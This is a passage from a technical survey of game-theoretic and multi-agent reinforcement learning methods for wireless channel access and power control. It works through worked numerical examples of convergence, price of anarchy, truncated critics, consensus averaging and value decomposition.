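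With separate receivers, the first logarithm differs from link to link, so the game generally has no exact potential. Selfish links on a single channel still converge because each goes to full power. The lack of an exact potential matters when links divide their power among several bands, as in Leshem and Zehavi's game.

### Guaranteed equilibria can still be poor

Suppose ten radios share ten channels, one with rate 10 and nine with rate 0.99. If all ten radios use the fast channel, each gets 1, and a radio that switches to another channel gets only 0.99. This is the only stable allocation, and it delivers 10 in total, whereas one radio per channel would deliver 18.91. The price of anarchy is therefore 1.89, and better learning would not reduce it.

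More users reduce this loss, because they fill the slower channels. *Evolutionary Game and Learning for Dynamic Spectrum Access* (Chen and Huang, 2011) models so many users that the share on each channel can take any value. At equilibrium, each channel's share of the users equals its share of the total capacity, every channel is in use, and the lowest user's rate is as high as possible. In the example with rates 6 and 3, the shares are two thirds and one third, the same 2-and-1 split that the three radios reached.

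Chen and Huang also give a learning rule for users who cannot see each other's choices. Each user stays on a channel for a whole period and uses how often it wins contention to estimate how many others share the channel. The users converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium, and in simulations they performed up to 70% better than with random access.

Convergence is more worrying in the access game with a collision penalty of c, because it ends with one radio capturing the channel. With k radios transmitting, the potential φ is 0 for k = 0 and 1 − (k − 1)c for k ≥ 1. For c > 0, its only maximum is at k = 1, so one-at-a-time improvement is guaranteed to end there.

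Interference games with symmetric gains have better equilibria. At every equilibrium, each radio is on the channel where it receives the least interference, which cannot exceed its average over the K channels. Total interference is therefore at most 1/K of what it would be if all the radios used one channel. The potential is highest where total interference is lowest.

Designers can also choose rewards that make the potential equal to total performance. Yamamoto describes a common form in which each device's reward is its own performance plus that of the neighbours it affects. When a device changes its action, its reward and the network's total performance then change by the same amount. The devices have to exchange information to calculate this reward, and they can still stop at a local maximum.

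Tekin and Liu (2011), in *Performance and Convergence of Multi-user Online Learning*, analyse how much information radios need to reach the best total rate. Each radio gets its channel's random rate multiplied by an interference factor that depends on how many radios use that channel. The best allocation may put several radios on one channel.

| What users know or can exchange | Result |
|---|---|
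| Only their own rates | With EXP3 and very small steps, they converge to Nash equilibria without randomisation for almost all channel parameters |
| The total number of users, and how many are on their current channel | The average total approaches the optimum |
| The total number of users, and that crowding lowers rates; channel rates are constant | They reach the optimum in finite time without communicating |

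In the first case, the small steps matter because large ones can cause cycles or chaos even in congestion games. In the second, the bound on regret after n slots grows roughly as $n^{1-1/(2M)}$ for M users. For ten users and a million slots, this is about 500,000 even with a constant of 1, so the guarantee is weak except in very small networks.

### Log-linear learning

Agents that only make improving moves stop at the first equilibrium they reach, but occasional mistakes can move them to a better one. In log-linear learning, one randomly chosen agent at a time revises its action, picking each option with probability proportional to $e^{u/T}$, where u is the reward it would get if the others kept their current actions.

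Take two joint actions, a and a′, that differ only in agent i's choice. The probability of moving from a to a′, divided by that of moving back, is

$$e^{[u_i(a')-u_i(a)]/T} = e^{[\phi(a')-\phi(a)]/T}.$$

In the long run, the share of time the agents spend in each joint action is therefore proportional to $e^{\phi/T}$. In the three-radio example, they split 2 and 1 for 74% of the time at T = 1 and 99.7% at T = 0.2. As T approaches zero, they spend nearly all their time where the potential is highest. This is a stronger result than reaching some equilibrium, but in the access game the outcome with the highest potential is channel capture.

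The drawback is a long wait. Suppose the transmitter and receiver from the earlier example, which earn 2 when both use channel a, 1 when both use channel b and nothing on different channels, start on channel b. To leave it, one device must switch to channel a by mistake, losing its payoff, and the other must follow before the first switches back.

| T | Long-run share of time on the better channel | Average wait to get there from b |
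|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 99.3% | About 300 revisions |
| 0.1 | 99.995% | About 44,000 revisions |
| 0.05 | Almost 100% | About 970 million revisions |

At one revision per millisecond, the last wait is about 11 days.

A radio usually can't observe the reward it would have received on another channel. It can try one other channel at random, then choose between that channel and its current one by the same formula, which leaves the long-run shares unchanged. This works if only one radio experiments at a time and rewards are steady enough to compare. If radios don't take turns, the trials must be rare enough that they seldom overlap.

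### Trial-and-error learning

H. Peyton Young's trial-and-error learning, introduced in 2009, requires no potential function and no knowledge of the rewards other actions would give. Each agent remembers a benchmark, which consists of an action and the reward it expects from that action. A content agent usually repeats its benchmark action but tries another with a small probability ε, and adopts the new action if its reward is higher than the benchmark reward.

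If the reward changes while the agent is repeating its usual action, another agent must have changed its own action, so the agent waits one more slot before reacting. If the reward is still lower, the agent becomes discontent and chooses at random until it accepts a new benchmark, which it does more readily when the reward is high. If the reward stays higher, it raises its expectation. The waiting slot prevents a neighbour's single experiment from making a radio leave a good channel. Matignon and colleagues list this as one of the coordination problems.

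Changing the joint action takes at least two experiments close together at an equilibrium, but only one successful experiment elsewhere. If the game has Nash equilibria without randomisation and every group of agents is affected by the rest, the agents therefore play those equilibria nearly all the time when ε is small. But they never stop experimenting, and ε has to shrink as the network grows. With ten radios and ε = 0.01, about one slot in ten already contains an experiment.

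Marden, Young and Pao changed the rule so that it favours the joint action with the highest total reward, whether or not that action is an equilibrium. Game of Thrones adapts this version to channel allocation. The modified rule applies even to Yamamoto's three pairs, which have no equilibrium for Young's rule to reach. But a content agent in a group of n experiments with probability at most $\varepsilon^n$. With ten agents and ε = 0.1, each experiments on average at most once in ten billion slots, which is about 116 days if a slot lasts one millisecond.

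Both rules also assume that everyone's actions fully determine an agent's reward. On a fading channel, a radio would mistake packets lost to fading for a change in a neighbour's action. Averaging over many slots reduces these mistakes but makes each learning step longer.

### Power control with fixed targets

A phone call needs a certain SINR and gains little from a higher one. If every link aims for a fixed target at the lowest possible power, selfish power control behaves much better than when links maximise their rates. Link i simply multiplies its power by the ratio of its target $\gamma_i$ to its current SINR:

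$$p_i \leftarrow I_i(p) = \frac{\gamma_i}{\mathrm{SINR}_i}\,p_i = \gamma_i\,\frac{\sum_{j\ne i} g_{ji}p_j+\sigma^2}{g_{ii}}.$$

It needs to know only its own power, target and SINR. Roy Yates showed in 1995 that convergence depends on three properties of the function I. *Contractive Interference Functions and Rates of Convergence of Distributed Power Control Laws* (Feyzmahdavian, Johansson and Charalambous, 2012) states them as follows.

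| Axiom | Condition | Meaning for a link |
|---|---|---|
| Positivity | I(p) > 0 | Noise alone requires some power |
| Monotonicity | If p ≥ p′, then I(p) ≥ I(p′) | More interference never requires less power |
| Scalability | αI(p) > I(αp) for every α > 1 | If everyone doubles their power, each link needs less than double, because the noise stays the same |

A function with these properties is a standard interference function. If it has a fixed point, meaning a set of powers at which every link exactly meets its target, there is only one, and the links converge to it from any starting powers.

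Uniqueness takes a few lines to prove. Suppose p and p′ are different fixed points, named so that p′ is larger for some link. Let i be the link with the largest ratio $p'_i/p_i$ and call that ratio α, which is greater than 1. No link's power in p′ exceeds α times its power in p, so monotonicity and scalability give

$$p'_i = I_i(p') \le I_i(\alpha p) < \alpha I_i(p) = \alpha p_i = p'_i,$$

which is impossible. For convergence, start all the links at zero power, and their powers rise to the fixed point. From powers that are more than sufficient, they fall to it. By monotonicity, any other start stays between two such sequences.

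If the earlier pair of links, with direct gain 1, leakage 0.5 and noise 0.1, both have a target SINR of 1 and start at equal powers, each follows the update p ← 0.5p + 0.1. From full power, their powers fall to 0.6, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.25, approaching 0.2, where each link has an SINR of exactly 1. Unlike radios that switch channels together, links can adjust their powers together without harm, because each raises its power when interference increases and never reverses direction. The powers also converge when links update at different times and use outdated measurements. Feyzmahdavian and colleagues prove this for a closely related class, contractive interference functions, and bound the extra time that limited delays can cause.

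The powers converge only if the targets are feasible. In this example, each link's SINR stays below 2 at any power, because half of every increase in power is added to the interference. At a target of 2, the update is p ← p + 0.2, so the powers grow forever. At a target of 4, it is p ← 2p + 0.4, and the powers soon roughly double at each step. Feyzmahdavian and colleagues use the similar function 2p + 1 to show that the three axioms don't guarantee a fixed point.

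In general, fixed targets are feasible if and only if the matrix with zeros on the diagonal and entries $\gamma_i g_{ji}/g_{ii}$ elsewhere has a spectral radius (the size of its largest eigenvalue) below 1. In the example, the spectral radius is half the target. Real transmitters have a maximum power. With this cap, the function still satisfies all three axioms and always has a fixed point, but links may reach the cap and miss their targets. If both links in the example have a target of 3 and a maximum power of 1, they settle at full power with an SINR of 1.67.

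The axioms also do not ensure fast convergence. For another standard function studied by Feyzmahdavian and colleagues, $4/(1+e^{-(p-2)})$, the distance to the fixed point after $n$ steps is roughly $\sqrt{6/n}$, so it takes about 60,000 steps to come within 0.01. If the interference function is contractive, as it is for the linear update with feasible targets, the distance shrinks by at least a constant factor in every step.

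Convergence does not show whether the targets were well chosen. *Base station cooperation on the downlink* (2010) restates Yates's result that lower targets never require more power from any link. An operator can therefore make an infeasible system feasible by lowering some targets, but the links cannot decide among themselves which ones to lower.

### Markov potential games

Queues, batteries and channel conditions make today's action affect tomorrow's rewards. In a Markov potential game, one function Φ tracks long-run values instead of single rewards:

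$$V_i(\pi_i',\pi_{-i})-V_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i}) = \Phi(\pi_i',\pi_{-i})-\Phi(\pi_i,\pi_{-i}),$$

where $V_i$ is agent i's expected discounted reward and $\pi_i$ its policy. A common reward always satisfies this condition. It is not enough that the game in every single state has a potential, because an agent's action may also change which state the others face next.

Under independent policy gradient, every agent follows the slope of its own value. Each of these slopes is also a slope of Φ, so together the agents climb Φ. They can all update at once if the steps are small enough.

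Sahitaj, Sasnauskas and colleagues (2025) summarise the known convergence rates in *Independent Learning in Performative Markov Potential Games*. In the earliest analysis, agents that estimate gradients from samples need on the order of $1/\varepsilon^6$ iterations to reach a Nash gap of ε. Later work reduced this to $1/\varepsilon^5$ and $1/\varepsilon^{4.5}$. With exact gradients, $1/\varepsilon^2$ is enough. Ignoring constant factors, reaching a gap of 0.1 takes about 32,000 iterations with the best sample-based method and 100 with exact gradients.

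Sahitaj and colleagues extend the theory to environments that react to the policies in use, for example when customers change their habits because a network serves them better. Agents then converge to policies that are approximately stable for the environment that results. These policies are also near a Nash equilibrium if the environment reacts weakly, but the reaction must be very weak for the bound to be useful. With 100 states, a discount factor of 0.9 and both measures of the reaction at 0.01, the bound allows a Nash gap of 9.1, although no agent's total reward can exceed 10.

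### Approximate potentials and learning on a live network

Few wireless systems have an exact potential over time. In a Markov α-potential game, the two sides of the equation for Φ may differ by up to α. *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games* (Etesami, 2026) gives guarantees for agents that see the full state and their own costs but not each other's actions. Their average Nash gap over T steps shrinks like $T^{-1/4}$ if they hold their policies fixed while they collect samples, and like $T^{-2/15}$ if they learn after every step. In both cases, an error remains that depends on α and on how strongly a single agent can affect the next state.

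A bound that falls slowly becomes small only after a very long run. Ignoring constants and logarithms, $T^{-2/15}$ reaches 0.1 after 32 million steps, or about nine hours at one millisecond per step, and 0.01 after more than 30,000 years.

One application in Etesami's paper is a congestion game in which each resource has its own changing state. In a radio network, a channel might be in good or poor condition, and its next condition depends on its current one and on how many radios use it. If adding or removing one radio has little effect on how the condition changes, the game has an approximate potential with a small error.

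### When radios see only their own queues

Radios rarely know the full state. In *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games*, Jordan and Kamgarpour (2026) assume that each agent's state depends only on its own past states and actions (decoupled dynamics), although its reward may depend on those of all agents. If the game at each step has a potential that also covers changes in an agent's own state, the whole game has a potential too. Each agent bases its policy on its last m observations and actions. The agents reach an approximate equilibrium without communicating, provided that old information loses its relevance quickly enough and learning covers the histories that matter. The amount of data they need does not grow exponentially with the number of agents.

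Jordan and Kamgarpour tested the method on two users that share a channel for six slots. Each user has either an empty queue or one waiting packet, and it reads its queue correctly only 55% of the time. Sending a waiting packet adds 0.30 to a user's reward, every transmission subtracts 0.15, and each user loses a further 0.35 if both transmit together. Each user therefore gets the most reward in a slot by sending a waiting packet while the other stays silent.

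The Nash gap fell by a factor of 10 to 100 within about 20 iterations, then levelled off, reaching a lower level when the users remembered more observations. Each iteration used 100,000 episodes, so 20 iterations amount to 12 million slots. The general error bound is too loose to be useful here, since for a memory of five observations it exceeds 140, although neither user can earn more than 6. The evidence that short memories work therefore comes from the experiment.

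The example also shows how restrictive the assumption of decoupled dynamics is. A transmitted packet leaves the queue with probability 0.8 whatever the other user does, and interference appears only as a penalty in the reward. In the collision model, if both users transmitted, both packets would stay in their queues, so each queue would depend on both users' actions. The assumption suits states such as a device's position, or a battery that loses the same energy whether or not a packet gets through.

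When a game has no potential function, independent states still help, but they guarantee less. In *Fully Online Decentralized Learning in Stochastic Games with Unknown Independent Chains*, Etesami (2026) analysed agents that observe only their own states and rewards and don't know how their actions change their states. The agents learn after every slot, without common episodes or signals. Each agent's average regret against any fixed policy that keeps a minimum of exploration shrinks like $T^{-1/2}$.

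For arbitrary rewards, this leads only to an approximate *coarse correlated equilibrium*, in which no agent would have done better by committing to one fixed policy in advance. Two radios that choose between two channels at random meet this condition, even though they waste half of their slots. The theorem also applies only after a long run. With two states and two actions per agent, the run must last 6.6 trillion slots, or about 200 years at one millisecond per slot, assuming that visiting both states takes an expected ten slots and that every combination of state and action is in use at least 5% of the time.

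Under a further condition, variational stability, the agents' latest policies converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium. Roughly, the agents' individual improvements must together point towards that equilibrium from any starting point, so the game can have only one equilibrium. The game of two radios and two channels fails this condition because it has two perfect arrangements.

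## Learning from neighbours in large networks

To raise the total reward of a network, a radio has to learn how its choices change the rewards of others. Measuring this across hundreds of radios would be impractical, but signals weaken with distance, so most of a large network is out of any one radio's range. A radio may therefore lose little by learning only from its neighbours.

*Scalable Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Networked Systems* (Qu, Wierman and Li, 2019) models the network as a graph. An agent's next state depends on its own action, its current state and its neighbours' current states. In radio, it also depends on the neighbours' actions, which the model can also include. The agents try to maximise the average of all their rewards. In the paper's wireless example, users send packets with deadlines to nearby access points. Two users are neighbours if they share an access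 point, where their packets can collide.

Users beyond a user's neighbours still affect it, because its neighbours' queues depend on what their own neighbours do. The exact Q-function for one user's rewards therefore depends on the states and actions of every user in the network. Suppose 25 users can each reach four access points and packets expire after two slots. Each user then has four possible queues and five actions, so a table of the Q-function has 20²⁵, or about 3 × 10³², entries.

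### How influence fades with distance

The *exponential decay property* limits how much distant agents matter. Let $z_{\text{near}}$ list the states and actions of all agents within k hops of agent i, and $z_{\text{far}}$ those of everyone else. The property holds if there are constants c and ρ, with ρ below 1, such that

$$\bigl|Q_i(z_{\text{near}}, z_{\text{far}}) - Q_i(z_{\text{near}}, z'_{\text{far}})\bigr| \le c\,\rho^{\,k+1}$$

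for every agent, every k, every joint policy and every pair of distant situations.

Discounting guarantees this property. A change k + 1 hops away takes k + 1 slots to reach agent i, and by then rewards have a weight of at most $\gamma^{k+1}$. The property therefore holds with ρ = γ and c = r̄/(1 − γ), where r̄ is the largest possible reward. The guarantee is weak when γ is close to 1. With γ = 0.9, the neighbourhood must extend 43 hops before the bound falls below 1% of the largest possible value. The decay is faster if each agent's state and action soon become independent of the network's initial state.

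Throughput is a long-run average, so it has no discount factor to help. Qu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Networked Systems with Average Reward*, point out that decay can then fail, because the model can encode NP-hard problems such as graph colouring. They prove that it holds if interactions are weak enough. Let $C_{ij}$ be the largest change that agent j's current state can make to the probability of any event in agent i's next state. For j = i, the change may also come from i's own action. Decay with rate ρ follows if

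$$\sum_j C_{ij} \le \rho < 1 \quad \text{for every agent } i.$$

For example, if an agent's own influence is 0.3 and each neighbour's is 0.05, four neighbours give a sum of ρ = 0.5. With fourteen neighbours, ρ reaches 1 and the condition fails.

Queues in the collision model violate this condition much sooner. Suppose each radio holds one packet until it gets through, and an empty buffer refills with probability λ. A full buffer stays full if the radio is silent, so the radio's influence on itself is 1 − λ. A neighbour can turn a certain success into a collision, which also changes the chance of a full buffer by 1 − λ. With n neighbours, the sum is (n + 1)(1 − λ), which is below 1 only if λ exceeds n/(n + 1). With four neighbours, λ must exceed 0.8, which is far more traffic than five radios can send through one channel. The condition therefore gives no guarantee of decay for an ordinary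 collision channel. Decay may still occur, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary, and Qu and colleagues found decay in most of the systems they generated at random.

### Critics that cover only a neighbourhood

In actor-critic methods, the critic estimates Q-values and the actor adjusts the policy to make actions with high estimates more likely. A *truncated critic* for agent i uses only the states and actions within k hops of i. States and actions farther away change $Q_i$ by at most $c\rho^{k+1}$, so leaving them out changes it by no more than that.

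The table shows the bound for ρ = 0.5 and the number of entries in a tabular critic when each agent has four states and two actions.

| Radius k | Error bound | Entries, agents on a path | Entries, agents on a square grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5c | 8 | 8 |
| 1 | 0.25c | 512 | 32,768 |
| 2 | 0.125c | 32,768 | 5.5 × 10¹¹ |
| 3 | 0.0625c | 2.1 million | 3.8 × 10²² |

Going from one hop to three cuts the bound to a quarter, but makes the table 4,096 times as large when the agents form a path. The table's size no longer depends on the total number of agents, but it can still be far too large to fill with experience.

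In the algorithm of Qu and colleagues, each agent follows its current policy for an episode, choosing actions based on its own state. After each step, the agent receives the states and actions of the agents within k hops and updates one entry of its critic, much as in Q-learning. At the end of the episode, it collects the critic values of those same agents, adds them up and makes the actions that preceded high totals more likely. The agent can leave out more distant agents because its actions hardly affect their values.

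The agents exchange messages only during training. With k = 0 they exchange none and are independent learners. With k = 2 or more, messages must travel beyond direct neighbours, which Qu and colleagues concede may be unrealistic in some applications.

Learning is guaranteed to approach a point where the slope of the average reward is small, with a remaining error proportional to $\rho^{k+1}$. The policy at that point can be far from the best joint policy, as it was for the transmitter and receiver stuck on the slower channel. It can also be unfair, as with other shared rewards.

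### Larger neighbourhoods need larger critics

Zhang and colleagues replace the table with a linear critic, which compresses the neighbourhood into d numerical features and learns one weight for each. Its error has two parts:

$$\text{critic error} \le \underbrace{O(c\,\rho^{\,k+1})}_{\text{agents left out}} + \underbrace{\text{approximation error}}_{\text{detail lost in compression}}.$$

A larger radius shrinks the first part but may increase the second, because the same d features have to describe more agents.

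The two parts also limit what training can achieve. With suitably shrinking learning rates, the smallest expected squared slope over T steps is

$$O\bigl(T^{-(1-a)} + \varepsilon^2 + \rho^{2(k+1)}\bigr),$$

where ε is the approximation error and a, which sets how fast the actor's learning rate falls, must lie between 3/4 and 1. The first term therefore shrinks more slowly than $T^{-1/4}$, so making it ten times smaller takes more than 10,000 times as many steps. The other two terms do not shrink with training at all. The proof requires the weak-interaction condition, and every policy must let the network forget its starting state at a guaranteed speed.

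Zhang and colleagues tested the trade-off on simulated maintenance units rather than radios. A unit receives a reward of 1 while healthy and loses 0.2 whenever it intervenes. Intervening barely helps the unit itself but greatly improves its neighbours' health two steps later. Lowering a radio's power is similar, since it hurts that radio and helps its neighbours. Under the simulation's equations, the average reward per unit is about 0.68 if all units always intervene and 0.05 if none do.

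The table gives the average reward per unit after 3,000 training steps, over networks of 8 to 64 units.

| Network and critic | k = 0 | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path, 16 features | 0.057 | 0.676 | 0.566 | 0.392 |
| Path, full table | 0.057 | 0.369 | 0.173 | 0.057 |
| Grid, 8 features | 0.058 | 0.625 | 0.058 | 0.058 |
| Grid, 64 features | 0.058 | 0.676 | 0.676 | 0.676 |
| Grid, full table | 0.058 | 0.058 | 0.058 | 0.058 |

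Most units learned to help each other with k = 1, but none did with k = 0. On paths, widening the radius to three hops with 16 features cut the reward from 0.676 to 0.392, because the critic was too small to encode the larger neighbourhood. Every radius from one to three hops worked with 32 features on paths or 64 on grids. The full tables did badly because 3,000 steps cover few of their entries.

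These results illustrate the trade-off but do not measure how common it is, because Zhang and colleagues screened five versions of the system and chose the one in which intermediate radii had the largest advantage. They place this version at the edge of the weak-interaction condition, but it is well outside by the definition above. Each unit stores its last action exactly, so its own influence is 1, and its neighbours add 0.8, for a total of 1.8.

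### When only the rewards overlap

Power control can have a simpler structure, in which no truncation is necessary. Dai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Distributed Scalable Coupled Policy Algorithm for Networked Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe links that raise, lower or keep their power in each step. Link i earns

$$\log(1+\mathrm{SINR}_i) - u_i p_i,$$

where $u_i$ is the price it puts on power and only neighbouring links count as interference. A link's power depends on its own actions alone, so changes do not spread from link to link. Link i's Q-function then depends exactly on itself and its direct neighbours.

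In Dai and colleagues' algorithm, each agent's policy also depends on the policy parameters of agents up to a chosen number of hops away. Agents get accurate parameters from direct neighbours and estimate the rest, updating these estimates by exchanging messages with those neighbours. They prove that the gradient of the total reward tends to zero. Their experiment used robots planning paths, so the method's performance on radios is unknown. Adding queues that depend on whether packets get through would also break the exact separation.

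### Averaging rewards by consensus

In consensus methods, each device repeatedly averages a number with its neighbours until they all hold roughly the network-wide average, so no central unit has to collect the rewards. *Consensus-based Decentralized Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Random Access Network Optimization* applies this method to four devices that share a channel and listen before transmitting.

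When the channel is idle, a device with a packet decides whether to send it, based on its last four observations and actions. The observations include how long ago each device last transmitted successfully, inferred from overheard acknowledgements. The device's reward is a penalty that grows with its own delay and queue. Once every device has decided, the devices average their rewards over three rounds. Each device then uses the averaged reward to update its own critic and actor.

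Suppose one device in a ring of four has a reward of −4 and the others have 0. In each round, every device replaces its number with the mean of that number and its two neighbours' numbers. After three rounds, three devices hold −1.04 and the fourth holds −0.89, close to the true average of −1. Each device sends one number per round, whereas many earlier methods exchange all the critic's weights, which here would be tens of thousands of numbers.

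The devices trained for 1,200 episodes of 5.4 milliseconds, or 6.5 seconds of channel time. The table compares the results, averaged over 20 runs, with three alternatives.

| Method | Total throughput | Lowest and highest device |
|---|---|---|
| Transmit with probability 1/4 | 39.8 Mbps | 5.4 and 15.0 Mbps |
| Random wait, best fixed range | 50.0 Mbps | 7.4 and 18.0 Mbps |
| Training with a central critic | 58.1 Mbps | 13.1 and 15.3 Mbps |
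| Reward consensus | 57.7 Mbps | 13.1 and 15.3 Mbps |

Consensus matched the central critic and learned somewhat sooner, probably because each critic had fewer inputs. The fairness comparison is less informative because, with random waits, the devices delivered only about 22 packets in an episode. If 22 packets are divided at random among four identical devices, the luckiest gets about eight and the unluckiest about three, which is almost exactly the measured gap. Random waiting would look much fairer over longer periods.

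The convergence theorem adds little to this evidence because its bound on the squared slope includes a term that does not shrink with more training or averaging. For four devices with rewards between −1 and 1, that term alone is at least 288.

Averaging also scales poorly on sparse networks. On a ring, reducing differences a hundredfold takes five rounds with four devices, about 140 with 20 and about 3,500 with 100. Even a perfect average makes it hard for a device to recognise its own effect. In a network of 100, a gain of 1 for one device raises the average by only 0.01. Truncated critics avoid this by leaving out distant rewards, but they require devices to exchange states and actions.

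### What the claim of global optimality assumes

In November 2026, *Foundation Model-Aided Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Wireless Random Access Network Optimization* extended the method with a pretrained critic. Most of the critic is a network already trained to predict the next state, using over 100,000 samples without rewards. The devices keep this part fixed and train only a small final part for their task, such as keeping data fresh or raising the lowest data rate. They also average rewards in batches. In simulations, they learned faster than devices that trained the entire critic from scratch.

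The accompanying theorem covers deep neural networks and bounds the gap to the best achievable performance, not just the gradient of the objective. Over N updates, this gap shrinks at a rate of 1/N, down to a floor set by errors in averaging, pretraining and the critic.

This stronger result depends on two assumptions. The first is that policies may depend on the global state. Devices get one another's delays from acknowledgements and typical signal strengths from slow broadcasts, which avoids the zero slope caused by hidden states. This works only if every device hears the acknowledgements for all the others.

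The second assumption concerns an action's advantage, which is how much better the action is than the policy's average. The slope of the current policy must predict these advantages with a small error in the situations the best policy would encounter. If the slope is zero, no joint action can have a large advantage in those situations, so no policy can be much better. The assumption therefore nearly rules out the traps that make cooperation difficult.

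The transmitter and receiver on the slower channel violate this assumption. When both use channel b, moving together to channel a has an advantage of 1 packet per slot, but the slope predicts an advantage of zero or less. The mean squared error is therefore at least 1, so the assumption cannot hold with a small error. The theorem is useful only for networks where agents cannot get stuck in this way, and checking for that may be as hard as finding the best policy.

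### Where locality fails

If all 50 stations in a dense network can hear each other, a one-hop critic includes every station, so truncation saves nothing. Spreading the stations over many channels helps only if they rarely switch channels.

Long-range interference is a subtler problem because signal power falls polynomially with distance, not exponentially. If transmitters are spread evenly over an area, doubling the neighbourhood's radius cuts the interference left out by a factor of four when received power falls with the fourth power of distance, but only by a factor of two when it falls with the third. *Global Convergence of Localized Policy Iteration in Networked Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) covers policies and Q-functions whose dependence on distant agents falls this slowly. A truncated critic still works in this case, but it needs a much larger radius.

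Links may also appear at random, for example when a vehicle passes or the weather carries a signal unusually far. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Networked Systems* (2020) replaces exponential decay with the bound

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\gamma^{X}\bigr],$$

where X is the number of steps that influence from outside the neighbourhood takes to arrive. If long links become exponentially rarer with distance, the bound falls almost exponentially. But suppose one distant transmitter reaches the agent directly in 1% of slots, at random. With γ = 0.9, the bound then never falls below about 8% of its maximum, however large the radius, until the neighbourhood includes that transmitter.

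Being able to exchange messages does not remove these errors. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Policy Optimization for Networked Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Continuous State-Action Spaces*, stress that a communication link differs from a physical influence. Two access points joined by a cable may not interfere with each other, and others that do interfere may have no way to communicate. The paper's bound has separate terms for distant states, limited features and distant rewards, but it assumes that the agents already know the local dynamics.

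The messages may have to use the channel that the devices are learning to share. In the four-device experiment, a data packet with its acknowledgement and waiting times takes 20 slots. Three rounds of averaging need 12 broadcasts, which would occupy 48 slots after every joint decision if each took as long as an acknowledgement. The simulation assumes that these messages take up no channel time. Sending rewards in batches reduces the time needed for messages but delays learning.

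Lost messages also bias the result. Suppose devices A and B have rewards of −4 and 0, and only B's message arrives. A moves to −2 while B stays at 0, so their average rises from −2 to −1. Both consensus theorems assume that every round preserves the average, so they don't cover this case. On a shared channel, messages are most likely to collide when traffic is heavy, which is also when the penalties they carry are largest.

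## Training together and learning to signal

Training agents together in a simulator or at a central unit keeps their messages off the shared channel. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Agent-Specific Preference* (Mu, Luan and colleagues, 2026) lists value decomposition and multi-agent proximal policy optimisation (MAPPO) among the notable methods for centralised training with decentralised execution. Pooling information this way makes learning less noisy, but it leaves several of the earlier problems unsolved.

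### What a central critic adds

In MAPPO, each agent's actor chooses actions from local observations, and a central critic estimates the value of the global state. Let η be the new probability of an action divided by its old probability, and A its estimated advantage. The actors maximise the average of

$$\min\bigl(\eta A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\eta,\,1-\delta,\,1+\delta)\,A\bigr),$$

where clip keeps η between 1 − δ and 1 + δ. With δ = 0.2, an actor gains nothing by making a good action more than 20% likelier in one round of updates. This restrains the overreactions through which simultaneous learners undo each other's progress.

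The critic helps to separate the effect of a radio's own actions from chance. Suppose radio B transmits whenever it has a packet, which happens in half of the slots, and radio A always transmits. A's successes look random to A. A critic that takes B's queue as input predicts a success when the queue is empty and a collision when it isn't, so neither outcome changes A's policy.

On average, though, the actors still follow the same gradient as before. The game between the transmitter and receiver stuck on the slower channel has only one state, so a critic that takes the state as input gets no extra information. If both use the faster channel less than a third of the time, exact MAPPO updates still lead them to the slower one.

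### Dividing one value among several agents

Value decomposition trains a joint Q-function that the agents can maximise separately. Value decomposition networks (VDN) write it as a sum:

$$Q_{\text{tot}}(a_1,\dots,a_N) = \sum_i Q_i(a_i).$$

QMIX replaces the sum with a neural network whose weights are never negative, so that

$$\frac{\partial Q_{\text{tot}}}{\partial Q_i} \ge 0 \quad \text{for every agent } i.$$

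Under this monotonicity condition, the agents' individually best actions together form the best joint action (Hu and Krishnamachari, 2026, *Wireless Communication Enhanced Value Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*). Ten radios choosing among five channels can therefore find it by comparing five values each, rather than searching through nearly ten million joint actions.

The restriction excludes the simplest channel-splitting problem. For two agents with two actions each, a sum of per-agent values can represent a payoff table only if the two diagonals have equal totals. When two radios earn a common reward of 1 for choosing different channels and 0 for colliding, one diagonal adds up to 0 and the other to 2. Each cell below gives the true reward, VDN's best fit and one of QMIX's best fits, assuming training covers all four joint actions equally.

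| True reward / VDN / QMIX | B on channel 1 | B on channel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A on channel 1 | 0 / 0.5 / 0.33 | 1 / 0.5 / 1 |
| A on channel 2 | 1 / 0.5 / 0.33 | 0 / 0.5 / 0.33 |

VDN gives all four cells the same value. QMIX cannot represent the table either, because B's better channel depends on A's choice, and a monotone function must rank B's channels the same way whatever A does. The QMIX fit shown happens to give a perfect arrangement the highest value, but another fit with equal error values a collision as highly as both perfect arrangements. QMIX can exactly represent some payoffs that VDN cannot, such as when two access points earn 3 if both use a fast mode and 1 otherwise.

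The poor fit can also make the radios switch together again. Suppose both radios prefer channel 1 and occasionally explore. Most samples are collisions, and most successes come from slots in which one radio tried channel 2. Under either method, the best fit therefore gives each radio a higher value for moving than for staying, so both move and collide again. Once they land on different channels by chance, the fitted value of staying is higher.

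VDN also has the shadowed-equilibrium problem in the climbing game. If it trains on random actions, its fit ranks each agent's actions by their average reward, as an independent learner would, and both agents choose the safe action c.

### One network for every device

In joint training, all devices often use the same neural network, which is called parameter sharing. The network learns from every device's experience, and a new device can download it. But if the network is deterministic, devices with the same observations always collide, like the two identical Q-learners that switched channels together.

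Randomness, memory and identifiers can break the symmetry. If five radios choose among five channels purely at random, each avoids a collision in only 41% of slots. With identifiers, one network can give each device its own channel from the start, mapping device 1 to channel 1, device 2 to channel 2 and so on.

Memory allows radios that follow the same rule to maintain a difference in behaviour that arose by chance. For example, two radios on a single channel might each wait after a success, transmit after waiting, and choose at random at the start and after a collision. The first success comes in slot 2.5 on average, and from then on the radios alternate perfectly, although each receives only its own acknowledgements. Without memory, the best policy that both radios can follow wastes half of the slots.

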